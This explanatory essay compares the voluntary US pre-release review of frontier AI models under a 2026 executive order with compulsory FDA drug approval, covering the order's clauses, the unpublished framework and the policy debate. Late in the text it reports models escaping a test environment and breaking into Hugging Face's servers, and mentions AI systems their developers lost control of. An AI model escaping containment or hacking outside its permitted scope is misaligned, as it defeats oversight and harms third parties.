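# Voluntary government safety review before release: how it works for AI models and drugs, and why developers may skip it

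## Optional review and compulsory approval: what the comparison with drugs means

Pre-release review means that a government body tests a product before the developer offers it to the public. The law requires this in some fields. In the United States, for example, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Lawyers call this kind of rule approval, licensing or preclearance. Where review is voluntary, a developer can decline it and still release the product. The United States has had a voluntary national scheme for the most powerful AI models since June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

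On 6 May 2026, a month before the signing, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a plan that sounded much stricter. He told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order to put new AI models through a process and release them once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He also thought it "really quite likely" that the tests would apply to every AI company, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the interview. The White House did not answer Bloomberg's question about whether companies would need permission to release a model.

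Others in the administration disliked the idea. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted on X that the president's policy empowered "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, took the post as a sign that drug-style approval was unlikely. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, pointed out that a draft of the order that leaked later in May already left the choice to developers and included a clause against licensing. Trump still called off the signing planned for 21 May, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

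Trump signed a softer version on 2 June. That day David Sacks, who had been the administration's AI czar until March and still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, tried to dismiss the comparison. In a post reported in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he answered the worry that the order "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'" by saying that it "expressly forbids" any new licensing, preclearance or permitting regime. The clause he cited is a little narrower. According to the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" such a requirement. The order therefore doesn't create a power to license, but agencies keep any powers they already hold under other laws.

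### Why the White House wanted an early look

Hassett was talking about one model in particular. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best ones available. General-purpose means that its developer did not build it for a single job, so the same model can draft a letter, work through a proof and write a computer program. A model that reads and writes code well is also skilled at hacking, because it can read other people's code and look for mistakes in it.

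Some of those mistakes are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider do things the software's makers never intended, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. According to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026), the AI company Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos in April 2026 that could quickly find and exploit vulnerabilities that had been in widely used software for decades. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to. Zero-day vulnerabilities are ones that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not repaired. Mythos could also chain several weaknesses into a more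 sophisticated attack.

A bank can run a model like this on its own systems to find and fix security holes, but a criminal can use it to find the same holes and break in. Government officials feared that attackers would do this before defenders could react. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to a small set of trusted partners, organisations that receive a model early, often so that they can fix the weaknesses it can find. Federal agencies also rushed to get access. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms, CSIS reports, and OpenAI soon gave its own select group a preview of a model with similar abilities.

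The comparison with drugs is imperfect. The White House wanted an early look at AI models partly to get a head start on fixing other software, whereas the FDA doesn't ask for a new heart drug early so that it can use the drug for its own protection. The White House's goal is reasonable but has little to do with proving that the model is safe.

### How drugs came to need approval

Congress built the American system of drug approval in two stages, each after a disaster. A 1906 law let the government act against adulterated or falsely labelled drugs, but it did not require makers to test a drug for toxicity before selling it. In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, hoping the liquid would appeal to children. The company had not tested the product, and the solvent was diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. FDA's *Milestones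 in U.S. Food and Drug Law* reports 107 deaths, many of them children, while a medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, reports 105.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stalled in Congress for five years. The outcry over the elixir got the bill passed and changed its contents, according to *Part II* of the FDA's own history. President Roosevelt signed the bill as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, and manufacturers then had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

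That rule was weaker than it sounds. Clarke explains in *50 Years* that a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing its papers if the agency did not object. Drug makers also routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try the drugs on their patients.

The second disaster happened mostly abroad. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, received the American application. Kelsey judged the safety data incomplete and kept refusing to approve the drug, despite growing pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link thalidomide to severe harm to unborn children, and Clarke writes that thousands of European babies were born with stunted or missing limbs.

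Thalidomide was a slightly odd case to change US law, because the old law had kept the drug from going on sale in the United States. But that had depended on one stubborn reviewer, and the drug would have gone on sale if she had let the review deadline pass without objecting. Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter rules for two years with little success. After thalidomide, both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously on 2 October 1962, and President Kennedy signed them eight days later, according to the FDA.

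Under the amendments, the FDA had to approve a drug before anyone could market it, so an unanswered application now kept the drug off the market. Manufacturers also had to prove that a drug worked, with well-controlled studies by qualified experts on people who had given informed consent, and they had to report serious side effects afterwards. Since 1938 the FDA had let some 4,000 drugs onto the market on safety alone, and in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether they worked.

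### From the first volunteer to the decision

A drug developer today needs the FDA's agreement twice, once to test a drug in people and once to sell it. Before testing in people, the company submits its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans, and the agency has 30 days to respond. The agency can delay or stop the trials with a "clinical hold" if, for instance, volunteers would face unreasonable risk. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes such holds as rare.

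Trials in people then run through three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people over several months, mainly to learn how much of it the body tolerates, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred people who have the disease, over several months to two years, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It shows whether the drug helps and is the phase most likely to reveal side effects that are rare or slow to appear. Between 25% and 30% of drugs pass it. At those rates, roughly six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 pass all three phases.

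The number of large trials a company needs at the end is somewhat unsettled. Two was the norm for decades, although Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. In February 2026 the FDA's then commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior colleague announced in a medical journal that one would be the default. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* warned drug companies that the agency could reverse this policy at any time. Makary left in May, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports a retreat under the agency's acting head.

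Once its trials are done, the company files a new drug application containing everything it has learned about the drug, including the reports of all its studies. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their own part, inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, manipulated or withheld data, and a senior official then decides whether to approve the drug. The FDA says it aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review, for drugs that offer a major advance, in six. A pilot scheme for drugs that met certain national priorities promised closer and more continuous contact with reviewers. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency has awarded no new places since Makary's departure, though the health department maintains that the pilot is still going.

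A company that is refused approval can run more studies, appeal or give up on the drug, but it cannot sell it. GovInfo's *New drugs*, the official text of the statute, bars any person from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect, and a neighbouring section makes doing so an offence. The penalties in GovInfo's text are up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, or up to three years and $10,000 for a repeat offender or someone who meant to defraud or mislead. Later laws raised the maximum fine for federal offences generally to $100,000 for an individual, or $250,000 if the offence is a felony or causes a death, and to twice those sums for a corporation.

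Even the higher fines are small for a large drug company, so the other sanctions are probably a stronger deterrent. The government can seize the goods and ask a court to forbid further sales. Since a 1943 Supreme Court ruling, prosecutors have also been able to charge the responsible executives personally, without showing that they intended the violation or knew of it.

### Four features of a review scheme

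A drug maker breaks the law if it sells a drug without approval, but an AI developer can legally release a model without going through a voluntary review. Schemes that share the label "compulsory" or "voluntary" can still work very differently, so it helps to ask four things of any scheme: who must enter it, what the reviewer tests and against what standard, whether the reviewer can block release, and what happens to companies that stay out.

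| Feature | Drug approval | US scheme for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must enter | Anyone who wants to sell a new drug across state lines | Nobody; developers may offer their models |
| What the reviewer tests, and against what standard | The company's evidence that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use | The model's hacking ability, against a classified threshold |
| Whether the reviewer can block release | Yes, by withholding approval | No; the order offers the government up to 30 days of early access and no veto |
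| What follows from staying out | Selling anyway is a crime | The order sets no penalty |

These features can vary separately. Under the 1938 drug law, manufacturers had to file an application before selling a new drug, but if the reviewer did nothing for 60 days, the drug was in effect approved. A scheme for AI could similarly require developers to submit their models without giving the government power to stop a release.

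Hassett's comparison with drugs is weakest on the standard a product has to meet. A drug that turns out to be dangerous can fail its review and be kept off the market. An AI model that crosses the threshold in the executive order becomes a "covered frontier model". The government would then like to see it before others do and help choose the trusted partners that get it next, but the model hasn't failed a review, and the process doesn't end with an official declaring it "proven safe". Sacks wrote that the order's drafters meant it only for models with a marked jump in hacking ability, not for every new version of an existing model.

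Outsiders also cannot read the standard for AI models. Drug companies know what kind of evidence the FDA wants. Görgen stresses that the agency makes its rules after public comment, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court, while the order's draft gave the testing of AI models to the National Security Agency, which works in secret by default. The signed order also has the NSA's director set the threshold. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" and wrong for AI, but grants that it is an established process. In July, the institute complained that AI companies had no clear public standard for what would make a model safe or dangerous.

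The AI scheme also requires more of the reviewer. The FDA mostly checks evidence that the company has produced, while government testers of AI work on the model itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already done this in 40 evaluations by May 2026, under voluntary agreements with developers. An older drug rule is a closer parallel. From the 1940s, the law required the FDA itself to test and certify insulin and penicillin, and later all antibiotics, until the government decided in 1983 that it no longer needed that control over antibiotics.

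Drug reviewers see every new drug that a company wants to sell lawfully, whereas reviewers of AI models see only the models that developers choose to submit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

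## How the United States scheme for AI models works

The US government began to arrange tests of unreleased AI models in 2024, almost two years before Trump signed the executive order. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department had set up the institute under President Biden as a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute its major new models before and after public release. The institute would work out how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

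Trump's administration kept the institute, renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus to national security. On 5 May 2026, the day before Hassett compared AI review with drug approval, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* explains that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Five developers had now agreed to give the government early access to their models.

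CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by then, including tests of leading models that had not been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release, and the agreements also cover testing afterwards, so the total does not show how often the government tested models before release.

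CAISI's testers were mainly interested in abilities that bear on national security, and developers often gave them versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. The public version of a model will usually refuse to write an exploit, so testing it mostly shows how well it refuses. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, so the government also wants to know what the model could do for someone who uses one. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

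### The draft that Trump did not sign

In May the White House tried to build a national policy on these agreements. On 20 May it invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in flight.

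Accounts of the reason differ a little. The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein write that Sacks called the president that morning and relayed an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* places the conversation the night before. It also cites a report that the top chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) cites reports that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also objected to parts of the draft, while OpenAI supported it. One complaint was that a 90-day review might stop companies from sharing new models with allied countries that run their own safety tests.

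The May draft would not have made review compulsory, though commentators have disagreed about this too. Under the draft, which Gizmodo printed in full, agencies would have designed a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days. The draft's clause against licensing matches the one in the signed order word for word. Steptoe, a law firm, however, told its clients that the draft "reportedly contained a mandatory pre-release review period of 90 days".

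The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two versions and found two notable differences. The government's early look shrank from 90 days to 30, although some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The White House also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps succeeded in delaying the order but had failed overall, because Trump then signed "practically the same document".

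Steptoe's mistake is understandable. Hassett had talked about drug approval on television, and a few days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory. The cut to 30 days was still a real concession. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that developers that took part would release their models later than those that didn't. They also wondered whether CAISI could keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

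### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of the signed order concerns the government's own computers. Section 3 covers the review of AI models and gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set it up. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. The order does not mention CAISI, although the departments had to consult NIST's director, among other officials.

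Under clause (a) the departments must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models to compare their scores. A hacking benchmark might require a model to find a planted vulnerability in a program or break into a practice network, but the tasks in this one are secret. The departments must also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Whether a model is covered depends on how well it hacks, regardless of its cost.

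The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Read strictly, the clause lets the NSA director set only the threshold and does not specify who decides whether a particular model meets it. BGR reads the clause more broadly, as giving the NSA director the final decision on each model. Under either reading, the government has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without seeing the assessment behind that decision.

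If the tasks were public, developers could train a model to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry American officials most. But keeping the tasks secret makes it hard for a company to tell whether a model it is still building will count.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, which has three parts. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The clause refers to models "under development", so the developer can ask well before the model is finished.

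Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or leak the model. A developer has good reason to care about these terms, because anyone who copies the model's files can run it without the developer's safeguards. The clause doesn't specify what officials should do during the 30 days. They might measure the model's abilities or start using it to look for security holes in federal systems.

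Third, the developer and the government can choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no way to settle disagreements about them. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might qualify, because Section 2 lists them among the organisations that should get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

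A place on the list could also be commercially valuable. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, point out that a delay that affects every customer at once barely changes competition between them, whereas a trusted partner gets new abilities while its rivals wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein had the same worry about the draft, which they thought would let officials pick winners and losers.

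Sacks relied on clause (c), which bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing of the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. The White House has gone further and denied that it oversees models at all. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, it wrote on social media that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

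### One model, from first contact to release

Suppose an American company has a new model almost ready in March 2027 and decides to take part. It plans to keep the model's files to itself and sell access over the internet. The next few months might go as follows.

| Date | What happens | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company asks the government whether the model is covered | None for the answer |
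| 15 March | Officials find that the model passes the hacking threshold, and the company gives them access | Up to 30 days before the partner stage |
| 14 April | Twenty trusted partners, chosen jointly, receive the model | None for the partner stage |
| 26 May | The company releases the model to the public | None |

The order doesn't specify how long the company waits for an answer or how long partners have the model, so the two weeks and six weeks used here are guesses. The 30 days end when partners receive the model, so it is misleading to call this a 30-day review before public release, as King & Spalding and many others have done. In this example, the government gets the model 72 days before the public does, and the company has been dealing with officials for 86 days by the time it can sell anything. With the full 90 days in the May draft, partners would have received the model on 13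 June and the public on 25 July.

Much of the security benefit should come from the partner stage, because a partner such as a bank can start its repairs in mid-April, six weeks before criminals can get the model. If a partner finds a hole in a program that thousands of other organisations also use, the repair has to reach them too. Section 2 of the order therefore set up a clearinghouse to check reports of vulnerabilities, decide which are most urgent and distribute the repairs. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July without naming the companies involved, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

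The company can move faster than this. Thirty days is a maximum, so the company might give officials only a week, and it could keep the partner stage short. If the model falls below the threshold, the company can release it straight away. It can also drop out partway through, because section 3 doesn't require it to finish the process or to wait if officials find something alarming.

Delaying a model's release can also weaken security. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a flaw in a company's current model that is already fixed in the next one. If the next model is held up for a month, customers have to keep using the flawed model for another month.

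The scheme is less clear about a company that skips the partner stage and releases its model straight to the public, because clause (b) then has no date of partner access to count back from. Presumably the 30 days would run up to the public release, but that would defeat much of the purpose, since banks would get the model no earlier than criminals.

### The unpublished framework

Section 3 is only an outline, and the departments had to fill in the details by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had finished on time. By then the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers therefore had some reason to want written rules.

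Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The framework isn't classified, but the official would not reveal its contents, saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that employees of the chipmaker Nvidia took part and that the meetings touched on open-source models. Companies that were not invited learned nothing about the rules. Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not reply.

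The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of the framework's contents on the same day. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework, who said it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are exempt. The sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to submit anything. xAI may therefore fall outside the newer scheme, even though it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

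The exemption fits awkwardly with the order's purpose. A company can switch off a closed model or add safeguards to it after release, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can also remove its safeguards. If an open-weight model could hack as well as Mythos, defenders would therefore need a head start even more than with a closed one. The exemption does little harm as long as American open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking, but it would become a serious gap if they caught up. The framework also excludes foreign models, and a voluntary American scheme could probably do little about them.

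The threshold remained unclear even to the companies involved. Ramkumar's sources warned that the White House and a developer could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. A model that is state-of-the-art in August may also be ordinary by the following spring, and it is not publicly known whether the threshold rises with the best models or stays at a fixed level of danger. If it stays fixed, more and more models will cross it, including those of developers such as Meta that might be exempt for now. If it rises, the government will see fewer models, but some of those it doesn't see may be as good at hacking as the one that prompted the order.

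Ramkumar wrote that developers of closed models above the threshold "would have to voluntarily submit" them. "Have to" is understandable even though the review is voluntary, because industry executives had told the paper that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model.

### The suit to see the rules

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to obtain the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies but allows agencies to withhold some kinds of information. On 7 August the group wrote to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House's science and technology office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the text of the framework, the names and terms of the participants, the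 legal basis, and the criteria for access to models.

Protect Democracy asked the four agencies to hurry, and the law gave them ten days to decide whether to do so. On the tenth day, the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a declaration the group filed (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group sued all four agencies in federal court in Washington on 1 September.

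In its complaint, Protect Democracy argued that companies could not know why the government had excluded them, and that Congress could not oversee a programme whose terms it had never seen. It also argued that delay would make the records useless, because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months and several rounds of decisions would be over before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

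The group also pointed to an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside research groups had published long analyses of what went wrong. The government had published nothing showing whether its own review would look for such behaviour. Judging by the order alone, the review does not have to, because clause (a) requires a measure of how well a model can hack, not whether it would start hacking unprompted.

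Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition from the left and the right that also called for the framework's release, and notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The commercial objection, reflected in her title, is that mostly big companies know the rules and can plan around them.

There is little reason to keep most of what Protect Democracy requested secret. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. An attacker would learn little from the terms on which a developer lends a model to the government, or from the criteria for choosing partners. The partners' names are more sensitive, because an attacker would learn where else to look for a copy of the model.

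The White House science office responded quickly to the suit, releasing 132 pages by 15 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything in them was blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Later in September the two sides reached an agreement about producing records. But in early November the National Cyber Director's office told Protect Democracy in a letter that it would not hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore still have to rely on the order itself and on what unnamed people have told reporters to learn about the framework.

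### The Accord and the changes at CAISSI

On 29 September 2026, Trump and a group of AI companies signed a second set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). CAISI accordingly became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

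The Accord followed several alarming reports about AI systems that their developers had lost control of. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. As of early November, his administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were policing themselves.

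The scheme got its first firm deadlines on 3 December. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The framework lets government officials use a particular model before others do. Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors, and the published deadlines don't require anyone to give the government a model. But the Accord includes companies that the framework may not, such as Meta and Nvidia. It is too early to tell how useful the audits will be, since the standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

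The White House has been taking closer control of the government's testers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

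In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and possibly more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

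CAISI has stopped publishing its results, which makes the critics' fear harder to test. The Associated Press says that Congress began to ask why in August, but Senator Budd had already written to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The news agency contrasts the lack of published results with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish what they find.

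## The case for keeping review voluntary, or having none

Most opponents of an "FDA for AI" in 2026 accepted government testing of new models as long as developers could refuse it. A smaller group wanted the government to have no role in releases because they expected any review to become compulsory eventually. David Sacks took both positions within a few weeks. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, writes that Sacks reportedly told officials in May that he would not oppose voluntary testing. He then lobbied Trump against the draft order, partly because a later administration could easily make the testing compulsory. In June he praised the order.

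Sacks gave the shorter window as his reason. He wrote that cutting it from 90 days to 30 was a "game changer" because developers could now "comply with the voluntary framework without delaying new model releases", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits him with securing both the 30-day limit and the voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one.

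He could well be right about the 30 days. A developer usually spends some weeks testing a finished model and preparing to sell it, and officials can examine the model during that time. Companies that release a new model every few months would find 90 days much harder to accommodate. But Sacks's promise also depends on keeping the open-ended partner stage short.

A review window short enough to place no burden on developers may also achieve little. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Insurance Journal that the order resembles security researchers' practice of privately warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. The software maker can act on such a warning at once, but a model doesn't come with a list of flaws to fix, and Thickstun could not see what the government planned to do with one in 30 days. In the two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the model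 found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software alone. Nobody could repair that many in a month, though officials might at least deal with the worst.

### Building on CAISI's agreements

The most detailed proposal for voluntary review, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), came out a month before the order and would not require new legislation. Developers would give CAISI any model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release, and CAISI would run objective tests it had published. If the results pointed to a threat to organizations such as hospitals or local governments, CAISI would alert CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The head of CISA could then declare that a significant incident was likely and imminent, and draw on an existing fund to help possible victims find and fix their weak points.

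Ball and Frazier thought developers would agree to this because no company wants to read that it skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. They imagined a company releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before an election and then taking the blame for a contested result. They also expected developers to take part to keep compulsory review "off the table". That motive is a little awkward for the case for voluntary review, because it works only while developers believe compulsion is a real possibility.

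The order adopted the early look but assigned the benchmark to the NSA and classified it. Dean Ball, who had favoured published tests, turned against the scheme. By late June, after the government had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, he was calling it involuntary licensing in practice. He complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

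Other supporters of voluntary review stress the working relationship between developers and government testers. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, wants Congress to give CAISI more money and contrasts its collaborative approach with the European Union's AI law, which relies on obligations and penalties. He notes that the big developers have mostly not objected to government testing. A developer that trusts the testers can let them examine a model without its safeguards and tell them which results worried its own staff. If the testers could block the release, it would have reason to hand over only what the law required. That trust is also easy to lose, and Ball and Frazier warned that developers would stop sharing information if CISA let it leak.

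This is a good argument for treating developers well, but it doesn't settle whether they should be able to refuse review. Governments can get a great deal of information by requiring it. Seidman records in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the drug company Parke-Davis sent the FDA about 72,000 pages in 1968 to get its anaesthetic ketamine approved. A developer is also probably least willing to cooperate when its own tests have gone badly, which is when the government would most like to see the model.

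### Who understands the model, and whose tests last

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, thinks developers are better able than officials to judge their models and have commercial reasons to be careful. Anthropic found Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests and restricted the model without a government order. When companies fall short, he would rely on lawsuits, which make them pay for actual harm and from which the industry gradually learns which choices are dangerous.

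Lyons also doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks can be measured even when they are complicated. A model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and its developers still cannot stop it from confidently stating falsehoods. A government certificate would therefore give people a false sense of security. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made the same complaint in an article reposted by Encode, adding that laboratory testing can reveal only a limited amount about a technology with so many uses.

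Both are persuasive about Hassett's phrase "proven safe", but less so about a test of one ability, which is what the order asks for. Ball and Frazier report that the British government's testers found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take people about 20 hours, so outsiders can evidently measure that kind of ability. Anthropic's restraint is also only one example, and a company that is losing to its rivals might behave differently. Lawsuits come after the damage, and a hospital might struggle to show which model an anonymous hacker had used.

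A related worry is that the law moves too slowly for AI. Castro says that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay prompted by Hassett's remarks, notes that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. A law that named particular tests would go out of date quickly, but Congress can impose a duty and let an agency choose the tests. The 1962 drug law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and lets the FDA decide what qualifies.

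### Competition with China

Trump said he postponed the order to protect the American lead over China. Castro expands on this concern, arguing that American companies would pay for compulsory review while foreign ones faced fewer constraints, and that anyone could still download open-weight models from abroad. In *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), AI executive Aaron Poynton argues that even a 90-day gap between competitors can matter.

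However, China reviews models too. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how Beijing made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and a year later required security assessments of generative AI services before public release. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model met their ideological demands. Loesel presents this as a warning about political control, but it also weakens the argument about the race, because Chinese developers have to wait for permission at home.

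The delays would not accumulate either. A one-month review makes each American model a month late, but the developer can train the next one during the review, so its lead shrinks by about a month in total. Reviews without a deadline would be a bigger problem. Castro is right that an American rule cannot stop foreign models, but early access for defenders is still worth having, because a bank that has repaired its software is also safer from an attacker with a Chinese model.

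### Objections to any scheme at all

Poynton opposed even the voluntary draft. He expected lawyers to ask whether skipping the review was risky, investors to treat taking part as a sign of responsibility, and agencies to consider favouring reviewed models when buying software. "Before long, the optional path becomes the expected one," he wrote. None of this requires a new law, so a clause against licensing would not prevent it.

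Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), was more favourable. He welcomed the rejection of licensing but thought a review built on classified benchmarks and federal decisions could "grow teeth later". Some supporters of compulsory review also see this possibility. An article in Just Security regretted that the order ruled out compulsory review, but argued that the order's benchmark provides the "scaffolding" for it.

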